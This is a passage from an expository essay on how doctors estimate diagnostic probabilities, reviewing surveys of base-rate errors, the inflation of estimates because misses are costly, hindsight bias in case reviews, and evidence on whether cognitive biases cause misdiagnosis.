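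Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms at triage instead of a diagnosis. Walsh-Blackmore thinks the problem is how doctors respond to the information, not that nurses provide it. All these patients already had heart failure on record, so a doctor could still find the diagnosis if the nurse wrote only "shortness of breath". But the doctor would lose any judgement by the nurse that heart failure was the cause this time.

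## Estimates for realistic patients: where the error enters

The emergency doctors who read the triage notes had to decide for themselves how likely an embolism was. The surveys that state all the numbers leave this step out. A doctor who puts the posttest probability too high may have started from too high a pretest probability, read too much into the test, or both. Researchers can tell which if they ask for an estimate before the test as well as after it, because the odds form of Bayes' theorem then gives the likelihood ratio the doctor must have used:

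implied likelihood ratio = posttest odds ÷ pretest odds

A doctor who raises an estimate of the probability of disease from 20 to 60 per cent after a test result has moved from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 6 to 4, and so has treated the result as having a likelihood ratio of 6. If that is the test's real ratio, any error in the final estimate came from the initial one.

### Doctors judging their own patients

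In 1981 Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead published *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a study of doctors treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how well the presence or absence of each symptom predicted the disease, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. In 1985 Poses and colleagues reported that experienced doctors overestimated the chance of a streptococcal infection in most of their patients with sore throats.

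Other researchers often cited the pneumonia study as evidence that doctors do use base rates. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, doubt that it shows this. A doctor can rank patients sensibly without any idea how common pneumonia is, just by knowing that a crackling sound in the chest points to it more strongly than a stomach ache does. Rottman and colleagues also conclude from the size of the overestimates that the doctors ignored the low base rate. That goes too far, since the doctors may have used a base rate faithfully but had the wrong one in mind.

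In their own study, Rottman and colleagues compared doctors who disagreed about how common the same disease was. They gave 68 residents at the University of Chicago five vignettes, each with five or six possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and the residents divided 100 per cent among the options. The residents then estimated what share of patients on the hospital's general medicine service had each disease. Because everyone read the same symptoms, residents who thought a disease was more common should also have thought it more likely in the vignette if they used their own base rates.

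Residents who thought a disease was more common gave it a higher probability for 21 of the 27 diagnoses, more than would be likely by chance (p = 0.006), but the link was weak. If two residents agree about the symptoms but one thinks a rare disease is twice as common as the other does, Bayes' theorem implies that this resident should give it about twice the probability. The average of the 27 published slopes is only 0.04, which means that a resident who believed a disease was twice as common gave it a probability about 3 per cent higher, for example 10.3 per cent instead of 10. Rough guesses about prevalence would flatten the slope, and Rottman and colleagues accept that they could not judge whether residents used their beliefs enough. The residents also estimated prevalence after making their diagnoses, so a resident who had just diagnosed appendicitis may have called it common for that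 reason.

The residents' estimates of prevalence were moderately accurate, correlating with the hospital's records at about 0.6 on average. Third-year residents agreed with one another more than first-years did, but they were no more accurate. For 18 of the 24 diseases, the average estimate was above the recorded figure. Residents put appendicitis at 0.6 per cent of patients, for instance, when the recorded figure was 0.1 per cent. They underestimated some other diseases, such as acute viral hepatitis, which they put at 0.5 per cent instead of 3.9. A few very high guesses can pull an average up, so the tendency to overestimate may be weaker than 18 of 24 suggests.

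### Four patients in primary care

In a survey published in 2021 as *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues asked for estimates at each stage. The 553 participants worked in primary care in seven American states and Washington, DC. Most were doctors, 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and more than half of all participants were residents. They filled in the survey on paper, without reference works.

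One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, a fever, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds low in her right lung. The other three had fewer symptoms or none: a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms at an annual visit, a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal electrocardiogram, and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. For each patient, participants estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published research to set the correct ranges, shown in brackets.

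| Disease and test | Median estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
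| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

All 12 medians are too high. For pneumonia, the median estimate fell from 80 to 50 per cent after a negative X-ray, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.25, compared with the published figure of 0.33. The practitioners therefore lowered their estimates slightly more than they should have, but they had started so high that pneumonia still seemed as likely as not. As a result, 72.5 per cent would still have prescribed antibiotics.

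The urinary results are harder to interpret. Doctors now distinguish bacteria in the urine without symptoms from a urinary tract infection, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that this change of definition contributed to the high estimates. A practitioner who answered 80 per cent after a positive culture may have meant only that the man had bacteria in his urine, which would have been correct. The mistake still matters, because 71 per cent of practitioners would have given him antibiotics.

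Morgan and colleagues mention base-rate neglect, anchoring and confirmation bias as possible causes of the overestimates, but their survey did not test for any of them. Resemblance could explain the pneumonia estimate, since the smoker is close to a textbook case, but not the 5 per cent estimate for breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms. That estimate may be too high because patients with breast cancer come to mind too easily, or because practitioners rarely think in fractions of a per cent. Many participants worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common, so their estimates may have suited their own patients better than those in the survey.

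### The mammogram and the stress test

For the woman at her annual visit, practitioners' median estimate rose from 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) to 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1). This implies a likelihood ratio of 19, within the published range of 13 to 33. Applying the same ratio to a starting estimate of 0.25 per cent gives 4.5 per cent, a correct answer. Judging by the medians, most of the error was in the starting estimate, which was about 20 times too high.

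Morgan and colleagues also calculated a likelihood ratio for each practitioner separately, and the median of those was 44.3. It can differ from 19 because the person with the median estimate before the test need not be the person with the median estimate after it. Three invented doctors show how:

| | Before the mammogram | After a positive result | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 1% | 50% | 99 |
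| Doctor B | 5% | 30% | 8 |
| Doctor C | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 81 |

The two median estimates give a ratio of 19, but none of the three doctors used a ratio close to that. The figure of 44.3 is therefore the better guide to how individuals reasoned, and it suggests that the typical practitioner gave the mammogram somewhat too much weight. Most of the error still came from the starting estimate, since a practitioner who started from 0.25 per cent and used a ratio of 44.3 would have reached only 10 per cent.

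Practitioners may not have worked forward from their starting estimates. Before the mammogram, the median estimate was 2 per cent among attending physicians, 5 per cent among residents, and 10 per cent among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A likelihood ratio of 19 would raise these to 28, 50 and 68 per cent, but the medians after a positive result were 50, 60 and 60 per cent. Some participants may have already believed that a positive mammogram means roughly an even chance of cancer, or may have written 50 per cent because they did not know. In that case, the agreement with the published likelihood ratio would be partly luck.

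The practitioners' median estimate stayed at 5 per cent after a negative mammogram, when it should have fallen to between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent. They thus made the same omission that Eddy criticised in a surgical article.

The error enters at a different point in the case of the woman with chest pain. The median estimate rose from 10 to 70 per cent after a positive stress test, which implies a likelihood ratio of 21, but the published ratio is only 2.0 to 2.7. A practitioner who started from 10 per cent and read the test correctly would have ended at about 18 to 23 per cent. One who started from a correct estimate but used a ratio of 21 would have ended between 18 and 49 per cent. Practitioners both started too high and gave the positive test too much weight, but the second error was generally larger.

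The medians imply a ratio of 19 for the mammogram, 21 for the stress test and 16 for the urine culture, although the stress test is much weaker evidence than the other two. Practitioners may treat any positive result as strong evidence, and may have been right about the mammogram only because it is a strong test. The implied ratio for the chest X-ray is only 4.8, but this may be because practitioners started at 80 per cent. A ratio of 20 would have taken them to 99 per cent, and many people may be reluctant to go that high. Morgan and colleagues warn that a high starting estimate leaves little room to adjust, which could make practitioners' interpretation of a test look more accurate than it was.

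### The same people and an abstract disease

The survey also included the Harvard question, reworded to give the sensitivity (100 per cent) and to replace the ambiguous "false-positive rate" with a specificity of 95 per cent. The practitioners' median answer was again 95 per cent, when the correct answer was 2 per cent.

Going from 1 in 1,000 to 95 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, but the test's real ratio is 20. For the mammogram, the same people's estimates implied a ratio of 19, or 44 if each person's ratio is taken separately, so nobody could have predicted from their answers to the abstract question how they would handle the mammogram. Most of them seem to have ignored the printed prevalence, but when they estimated the pretest probability themselves, they at least rated the diseases they had thought more likely before the test as more likely after a positive result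 too.

The comparison covers only four diseases, and asking for the pretest estimate first may have prompted practitioners to use it. Morgan and colleagues concede that this order may not match how practitioners normally work. One participant remarked that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Even so, the comparison suggests that doctors make a less severe mistake when judging a patient than when working from printed figures, as in the classic surveys. With patients, they seem more likely to use a wrong base rate than to leave it out.

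### Istanbul

Ataç and colleagues interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul in person in 2021 and 2022, using an adapted version of the American survey (*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*). They kept three of the diseases and replaced cardiac ischaemia with two cancers and Covid-19. The table gives the physicians' median estimates, with the published evidence in brackets, and the likelihood ratios implied by each.

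| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | Physicians' implied ratio | Ratio implied by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 9 | 13–32 |
| Cervical cancer, smear test | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 19 | 14 |
| Colorectal cancer, stool blood test | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 13 | 12 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 23 | 1.3 |
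| Urinary tract infection, urinalysis | 40% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8.3%) | 14 | 9 |
| Covid-19, PCR test | 80% (45–56%) | 99% (95.4%) | 25 | 16–25 |

For the three cancers, nearly all of the error was in the starting estimate. The physicians put the chance of cervical cancer before a smear at 500 times the published figure, but adjusted it about correctly after a positive result. If they had started from the published 0.06 per cent for colorectal cancer and adjusted as they did, they would have ended at 0.8 per cent instead of 40. For pneumonia, as for the stress test in America, the error was mainly in the adjustment. The median answer to the abstract question was again 95 per cent.

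Some of the reference figures are questionable. In the Istanbul evidence, a positive chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, half the American figure. Ataç and colleagues describe their patients with infections as having symptoms, but for urinary infection they used the same 0 to 1 per cent range that Morgan's panel had chosen for a man with hardly any symptoms. They also put the chance of Covid-19 after a negative test at 0.04 per cent, whereas the physicians estimated 50 per cent. A negative swab could lower the probability from around 50 per cent to 0.04 per cent only if the test missed fewer than one infected person in 2,000, which is hard to believe. The physicians' estimate was probably too high, but not by the factor of more than 1,000 that these figures imply.

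These doubts do not affect the abstract question, which arithmetic can answer. For realistic patients, the right answer has to come from the medical literature, so a survey's finding that doctors are wrong is only as reliable as that literature's description of the patient. This objection does not apply to the cancer estimates, because no plausible correction would bring the prevalence among women without symptoms close to 5 or 10 per cent.

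### Doctors who guess too low

Other studies found errors in both directions. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022) compares clinicians' pretest estimates for patients in vignettes with those of a statistical model. It classifies 56 per cent of the clinicians' estimates as too high, 23 per cent as about right and 21 per cent as too low. Most of the underestimates were for patients who probably had influenza.

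De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, gave 287 general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States vignettes about sore throats and abdominal pain. They built the vignettes from clinical scores, which convert a patient's findings into a probability.

| Practitioners' estimates | Too low | Correct | Too high |
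|---|---|---|---|
| Streptococcal sore throat | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Appendicitis | 61% | 29% | 10% |

The probabilities for appendicitis came from hospital studies, and De Alencastro and colleagues suspect they were too high for general practice. Even a patient with almost none of the signs had a supposed risk of up to 39 per cent. Some of the practitioners' low estimates may therefore have been right.

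Physicians may judge rare diseases too likely and probable ones not likely enough because they pull every estimate towards the middle of the scale. This could explain much of the overestimation in the American and Turkish surveys, since most of their patients were very unlikely to be ill. It does not explain why practitioners gave the smoker with a cough an 80 per cent chance of pneumonia when the actual chance was 25 to 42 per cent.

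Medians also don't show how much doctors disagree. In *Generating pre-test probabilities* (2004), 819 British and Australian doctors gave widely different estimates for the same patients, and their training and type of practice were poor predictors of accuracy. *Clinical experience did not reduce the variance in physicians' estimates* (Cahan, Gilon and colleagues, 2005) reports that more experienced doctors in Jerusalem agreed no more closely about patients with chest pain. In Morgan's survey, the middle half of the pretest estimates for urinary infection ran from 10 to 50 per cent. After a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 9, two doctors who started at 10 and 50 per cent would reach 50 and 90 per cent, even if both applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

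### The cost of missing a disease

A doctor may also state a high probability without literally believing it. Missing a cancer is far worse than investigating a healthy woman, so a doctor asked how probable cancer is may instead report how strongly the case calls for action. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) offer this as a possible explanation of Morgan's results in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*.

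Harms like these should affect what a doctor does. The table gives the total harm among 100 similar patients, assuming that treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm and leaving a sick one untreated does 9.

| Probability of disease | Harm if the doctor treats all 100 | Harm if the doctor treats none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 45 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 20% | 80 | 180 |

At 10 per cent, treating everyone means 90 needless treatments, and treating nobody means 10 missed cases at 9 units each, so the two policies are equally bad. Above 10 per cent, treatment is right. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the general rule, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975, is:

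treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (r + 1)

A doctor who treats a patient with a 15 per cent chance of disease may therefore be entirely rational. On the account that Nixon and colleagues propose, the trouble is only that the doctor reports a much higher figure than 15, having multiplied the odds of disease by r:

stated odds = r × true odds

They calculated that r would have to be 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease to produce Morgan's results. They left out urinary infection because they doubted the data. They consider these values believable attitudes to risk, and they derived a similar figure, 14.7, from earlier research on doctors' attitudes to pneumonia. But they present the account as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested in a clinical setting.

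It fits the positive mammogram well. With r at 16.7, a doctor who correctly believes that the woman's chance of cancer is 0.3 per cent will say 5 per cent. After a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 19, the doctor will believe the chance is 5.4 per cent and say 49 per cent. The survey medians were 5 and 50 per cent.

The same survey also contains evidence against the account. Because r multiplies the odds both before and after the test, it cancels out when the later odds are divided by the earlier ones, so the implied likelihood ratio should equal the real one. For the stress test, the implied ratio was about eight to ten times too large. Doctors who inflated both estimates by a constant factor would have gone from 10 per cent to about 20, not 70, and would not have stayed at 5 per cent after a negative mammogram. Letting r change with every result would allow the account to fit almost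 any answer. There might still be a reason for r to rise after a positive result, since a doctor who ignored the result and missed the disease would be harder to excuse.

The greater harm of a missed diagnosis explains answers to the abstract question even less well. To turn 2 per cent into 95 per cent, a miss would have to be about 950 times as bad as a false alarm, yet the question doesn't name the disease. Practitioners also gave a median of 5 per cent for the chance of disease after a negative result on this test, which detects every case. The true probability is zero, and weighting it by the harm of a miss cannot raise it.

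Some doctors may nevertheless let the relative harms of misses and false alarms affect their probability estimates for real patients, and this would be a harmful habit. Suppose again that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that a patient's true chance of disease is 2 per cent. The doctor multiplies the odds by 9, gets a probability of 16 per cent, and treats the patient because this is above the 10 per cent threshold. The threshold already accounts for the harm of a miss, so the doctor has counted that harm twice and treated someone whose true chance of disease was well below the threshold.

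### Telling inflated estimates from mistaken ones

*Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities* (Heckerling, Tape and Wigton, 1992), the study behind the figure of 14.7, has data on whether physicians who most dread missing a disease give the highest estimates, as they should if doctors inflate their estimates. In the study, 52 physicians ordered chest X-rays for 886 emergency patients and estimated each patient's probability of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray. They separately rated how bad it would be to miss a pneumonia and how bad to order a needless X-ray. Those who thought a miss much worse than a needless X-ray gave lower estimates on average, with a correlation of about −0.3.

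This apparent refutation is inconclusive because the study included only patients who had an X-ray. A physician who dreads missing pneumonia will X-ray people who probably don't have it, and honest estimates for those people will lower the physician's average. To settle the matter, Heckerling and colleagues would have needed estimates from different physicians for the same patients.

Two other findings support this. The house officers whom Poses and Anthony studied gave lower estimates of bacteraemia for the patients it was most likely to kill, although concern about missing it should have raised them. The general practitioners in Switzerland and America tended to underestimate appendicitis, which is more dangerous than a sore throat, but the doubtful reference figures weaken that comparison. Their decisions are stronger evidence. In 318 answers they put the chance of appendicitis below 50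 per cent, the level under which De Alencastro and colleagues expected them only to treat the symptoms, yet in 124 of these they ordered further tests or started treatment. Evidently at least some of them could report that a disease was unlikely and still act on its danger.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving doctors identical findings and varying only the consequences of a miss. One group could be told that the suspected infection clears up by itself, and another that it is fatal without prompt treatment. If doctors factor the consequences into their estimates, the second group should give a higher probability. Researchers could also ask how many of 1,000 such patients have the disease, and pay doctors for accuracy, which would give them a reason to leave the consequences out. Nixon and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask about consequences and intended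 actions as well as probabilities, so that doctors can express their concern separately from their estimates.

Another test is to tell doctors the true prevalence, which corrects a mistaken belief but leaves the harm of a missed diagnosis unchanged. Calvet, Lemiale and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*, did something close to this with 25 intensive care physicians. They asked about Pneumocystis pneumonia, a severe lung infection, in patients with weak immune systems and acute respiratory failure. The infection occurred in 4.1 per cent of these patients, and a positive blood test for beta-D-glucan raised the probability to 23 per cent. The physicians' median estimates were about 20 per cent before the test and 50 per cent after a positive result. The error came from their high starting estimate, since in a group of patients where 20 per cent did have the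 infection, a positive result raised the probability to 64 per cent.

After Calvet and colleagues presented the real figures, the physicians' median estimate of the incidence was only 2 percentage points too high, and their median estimate of the probability of infection after a positive test was 3 points too low. The infection was as dangerous as before, so if its danger had inflated the first estimates, it should have inflated these too. But the presentation included the posttest probabilities, so the physicians may have repeated numbers they had just seen.

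## Do these heuristics cause misdiagnosis?

Misjudging a probability can cause misdiagnoses, but a misdiagnosis does not prove that the doctor misjudged a probability. Of the 375 people who tested positive for the invented infection, 90 were infected. A doctor who put the chance of infection at 85 per cent and diagnosed all 375 with it would be wrong about 285 of them. A doctor who correctly put the chance at 24 per cent, and so diagnosed none of them with the infection, would still miss the 90 who had it.

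Surveys cannot establish how often this happens in practice. Many practitioners in the survey by Morgan and colleagues would have prescribed needless antibiotics, but the patients were hypothetical. Researchers studying real patients have mostly started from known errors and worked backwards to a cause, and they disagree about their findings.

### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, believes that many misdiagnoses come from recognisable and often preventable errors in thinking. But in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, Croskerry (2002) described mental shortcuts as especially well adapted to emergency departments, where time and resources are short. In *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) described the remedy as training doctors to watch their own thinking, recognise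 when it tends to go wrong, and use strategies to avoid the error.

This approach usually draws on *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In the common interpretation, heuristics belong to System 1, and a misdiagnosis occurs when System 2 fails to correct them.

Much of the evidence comes from reviews of past errors. Mamede and colleagues note that such reviews have found cognitive factors in about three-quarters of diagnostic errors. One review of 100 errors in academic hospitals attributed only about 3 per cent to lack of knowledge and the vast majority to flawed reasoning. Teachers have taken up this conclusion. For example, Ginsburg (2025) tells first-year residents in the lecture *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* that medical errors result largely from faulty thinking rather than ignorance.

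The two are harder to separate than these figures suggest. In one of the 100 cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis because of a high white cell count, although the count was stable and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified this as overestimating the usefulness of a finding. But a doctor who did not know that the disorder could explain the count would have made the same mistake.

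Doctors' accounts of their own errors also depend on what researchers ask. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and choose from a list of ten biases. The physicians blamed an average of 3.08 biases per error, most often anchoring (60 per cent), premature closure (58 per cent) and availability (46 per cent). They also divided responsibility among the situation, data gathering and cognitive bias, with no separate category for lack of knowledge. Even so, the residents among them cited lack of knowledge and experience as the main factor. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 American residents who were learning to identify biases found an average of 3.7 in each of their own cases, but 11 of them (46 per cent) also reported gaps in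 their knowledge. The corresponding figure in the review of 100 errors was 3 per cent.

Geoffrey Norman, a medical education researcher at McMaster University, has long disputed the emphasis on bias. In *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning* (2010), Norman and Eva described a consensus that most diagnostic errors result from biases, usually in System 1, and compared it with research on how clinicians reason. In *Dual processing and diagnostic errors*, Norman concluded that System 1 is no more prone to bias or error than System 2. Doctors often recognise a disease by unconsciously matching a patient to one they remember, which works well if they have seen enough patients. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, therefore gives knowledge the central role in diagnostic expertise.

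If errors come from hasty intuition, doctors should make fewer when they slow down. If errors come from missing knowledge, slowing down should help little, but experience should help a great deal.

The evidence on speed mostly favours Norman. Sherbino and colleagues found that doctors reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, though this may only mean that easy cases are quick to solve. Experiments in which researchers told some participants to hurry and others to be thorough are more informative, and several found no difference in accuracy. In an experiment with much harsher time pressure, novices made more errors, but the experimenters kept telling them that they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious.

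Slow thinking also produces errors. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study, many of the German physicians who wrote down their working calculated deliberately but used the wrong formula.

A recent experiment gives some support to the view that these heuristics cause misdiagnosis. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding at the beginning or the end. Students should have spent less time on those cases if the finding made them stop thinking too soon, and more if it made them weigh more diagnoses against one another. The paper's title states its conclusion, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. Experienced doctors might respond differently, and the researchers had written the cases to mislead.

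Experience has a less consistent effect than Norman's account predicts. Senior residents and practising doctors generally make fewer diagnostic errors than junior residents, but most studies of practising doctors find that accuracy declines slightly with age. A benefit from experience would not rule out bias, since doctors might learn to recognise when their first impression is likely to be wrong.

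Bias and gaps in knowledge can also combine to cause errors. The Brazilian residents who had practised telling similar diseases apart resisted availability bias better than those who had not. Their colleagues' errors required both a misleading recent case and a gap in knowledge, so neither can be singled out as the real cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, holds that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. That is a reasonable reading of a divided literature, but a reliable estimate of each one's share would require reviewers who can identify biases accurately.

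### Reviewing a case when the outcome is known

Reviewers of a misdiagnosis already know the right answer. People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how well they could have predicted it, which is called *hindsight bias*. This is an error about probability, so it directly affects any judgement of what a doctor should have believed.

Hal Arkes and colleagues demonstrated hindsight bias in physicians in 1981. They gave 75 physicians the history of a 37-year-old bartender with painful, swollen joints and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four diagnoses. One group received only the history and some laboratory results. The other four groups received the same information, but the first sentence also told each group that a different one of the four diagnoses was correct.

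The physicians who did not know the outcome gave Reiter's syndrome (a form of arthritis that follows an infection) an average probability of 44 per cent and gout 29 per cent, which left 27 per cent for hepatitis and post-streptococcal arthritis combined. Physicians told that one of these two less likely diseases was correct rated it two to three times as probable as the first group did. Those told that the diagnosis was Reiter's syndrome or gout showed no such bias, perhaps because both already seemed likely.

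Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) looked for hindsight bias among 160 physicians and trainees at four clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss a case before hearing the diagnosis. Less experienced doctors showed the bias in both easier and harder cases, while more experienced doctors showed it only in the easier ones.

Hindsight bias has a modest effect across many kinds of task. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between zero and about a quarter of people, depending on the task and what they learn about the outcome.

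The effect can be much larger when doctors judge one another. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to rate the care in four written cases. The researchers randomly varied whether each doctor was told that the patient had done well, told that the patient had done badly, or told nothing about the outcome.

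| Case | Rated care adequate: outcome not given | Rated care adequate: bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: outcome not given | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 84% | 44% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma | 31% | 9% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain | 8% | 5% | 49% | 62% |

The care in each case was identical whatever the outcome. The lower ratings of care are an example of *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out. The higher estimates in the last column show hindsight bias. A bad outcome is some evidence that bad outcomes are common, but one patient is not enough to justify doubling an estimate. In a fourth case, about a headache, the outcome made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this was because doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whether or not it had occurred.

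As *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out, reviewers who know the final diagnosis will think it was more probable at the time than it was. They will then fault the reasoning of a doctor who sensibly thought it unlikely. Reviews of errors are especially prone to this problem because hospitals are more likely to investigate when a patient has come to harm.

*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether reviewers can identify biases. The reviewers were 37 physicians who belonged to a society for improving diagnosis and so had reason to know about biases. Each read eight accounts of how a doctor had investigated a patient and used a list to mark which biases were present. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

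The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis appeared right and 3.45 when it appeared wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

If a reviewer knows nothing else about a case, a wrong diagnosis is evidence of poor reasoning, because poor reasoning leads to wrong diagnoses more often than good reasoning does. But these reviewers could read how the doctor had proceeded, so this inference is a weak defence of their higher count, and it cannot explain why they disagreed with each other. A better defence is that Zwaan and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, each with two plausible diagnoses, and reviewers might agree more about a blatant error. The experiment greatly weakens the reviews that blame biases for most misdiagnoses, though it does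 not prove that biases are harmless.

### A hundred names for a mistake

The lists of biases that reviewers use make it harder for them to agree. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, report that researchers have identified more than 100 cognitive biases in medicine, and describe a dozen of the best known. Watari and colleagues shortened their own list to ten, partly because they thought some of the biases overlapped.

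Anchoring, premature closure, confirmation bias and expectation bias (arriving at the result one expected) can all describe a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too soon. The emergency doctors who tested less often for embolism when a triage note mentioned heart failure could fit all four descriptions, so two reviewers could agree completely about what those doctors did and still label it as different biases.

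The list also differs greatly from the 1974 theory. Only three of the dozen are Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics. Some of the others have little to do with judging probability, such as the "bandwagon effect" (going along with colleagues) and "zebra retreat" (abandoning a rare diagnosis, for instance out of tiredness or fear of looking foolish). Even representativeness has changed meaning. In the medical list, it is mainly a reason for missing diseases that do not look typical, and base-rate neglect, which it was originally supposed to explain, is a separate bias.

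A finding that "cognitive bias" contributed to an error therefore says little about whether representativeness, availability or anchoring did.

### What systematic reviews have found

Experiments and prospective studies can avoid some of the problems of retrospective studies. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies, covering 6,810 physicians, that defined a bias or personality trait in advance and measured an outcome. Every study found at least one bias or trait that affected physicians. Biases were associated with diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5 to 77 per cent of the cases presented.

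These percentages do not show how often biases cause errors in practice. Fourteen of the 20 studies used written cases, some of them designed to mislead, and the reviewers rated 12 of the studies as low in quality. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9 to 87.8 per cent and that of availability from 7.8 to 75.6 per cent. The highest figure for each came from 41 residents' written accounts of their own errors, which are open to hindsight. (The review also contains a slip. It presents 2.31 and 2.03 as odds ratios for the benefit of reflection, but these are the average scores out of 4 in Mamede's experiment.)

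In one of the better studies, Crowley and colleagues used a computer system to detect biases as 71 pathologists and trainees examined images of skin biopsies. They found biases in about half of the wrong diagnoses and about a fifth of the correct ones. This association doesn't prove that the biases caused the errors, since a difficult biopsy could make both a shortcut and a wrong diagnosis more likely.

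Only two of the 20 studies measured what happened to patients, and both examined doctors' tolerance of uncertainty, a personality trait rather than a heuristic. In one, obstetricians who tolerated ambiguity better had a higher rate of heavy bleeding after birth among their patients (9.7 versus 6.5 per cent). In the other, paediatricians' discomfort with uncertainty did not affect how many infants they admitted to hospital. The review therefore contained no evidence that representativeness, availability or anchoring had harmed a patient.

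Newer reviews have added more to the list of biases than to the evidence on outcomes. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, found 28 biases in 16 articles, only nine of which reported original research. One of the nine examined patients who needed intensive care within 48 hours of being sent from an emergency department to an ordinary ward. Its investigators found confirmation bias in 55.6 per cent of the cases from 2020, but they had chosen patients whose first assessment had turned out to be inadequate, so hindsight may have influenced their judgements.

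*Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) reports an association between biases and worse outcomes for patients. It also calls for stronger evidence and objective methods of identifying biases. Without such methods, someone may notice a bias because the outcome was bad, and the association would then appear even if the bias had done no harm.

### When a shortcut helps

Reviews that start from errors also leave out the cases in which a shortcut worked. Amoretti and Lalumera divide biases into three groups. The first consists of shortcuts that are reliable in what they call safe environments, where diseases follow stable patterns, the information is accurate and unusual cases are rare. A patient with textbook signs of appendicitis probably has appendicitis, and a doctor who recognises them will get the patient to surgery sooner. Likewise, a doctor who thinks of influenza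 more readily during an epidemic is responding to a real rise in prevalence.

These are good examples of useful heuristics but not of useful biases, and Amoretti and Lalumera accept that such shortcuts no longer count as biases.

Their second group consists of errors that lead to useful action. A doctor may conclude too quickly that a patient with ear pain and fever has a bacterial infection and prescribe an antibiotic, which does little harm if the conclusion is wrong and prevents complications if it is right. But when the treatment threshold is low, a doctor can prescribe the drug without making this error, while correctly believing that the infection is probably not bacterial. A doctor with an accurate estimate is also more ready to reconsider if the patient does not improve.

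The third group contains biases with no benefit, including overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Base-rate neglect seems out of place here because representativeness is in the first group, and judging by resemblance is one way of neglecting base rates. In the appendicitis example, the doctor who relies on resemblance may also ignore how common appendicitis is, but this does no harm because appendicitis is common among patients with those signs.

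### Teaching doctors about their biases

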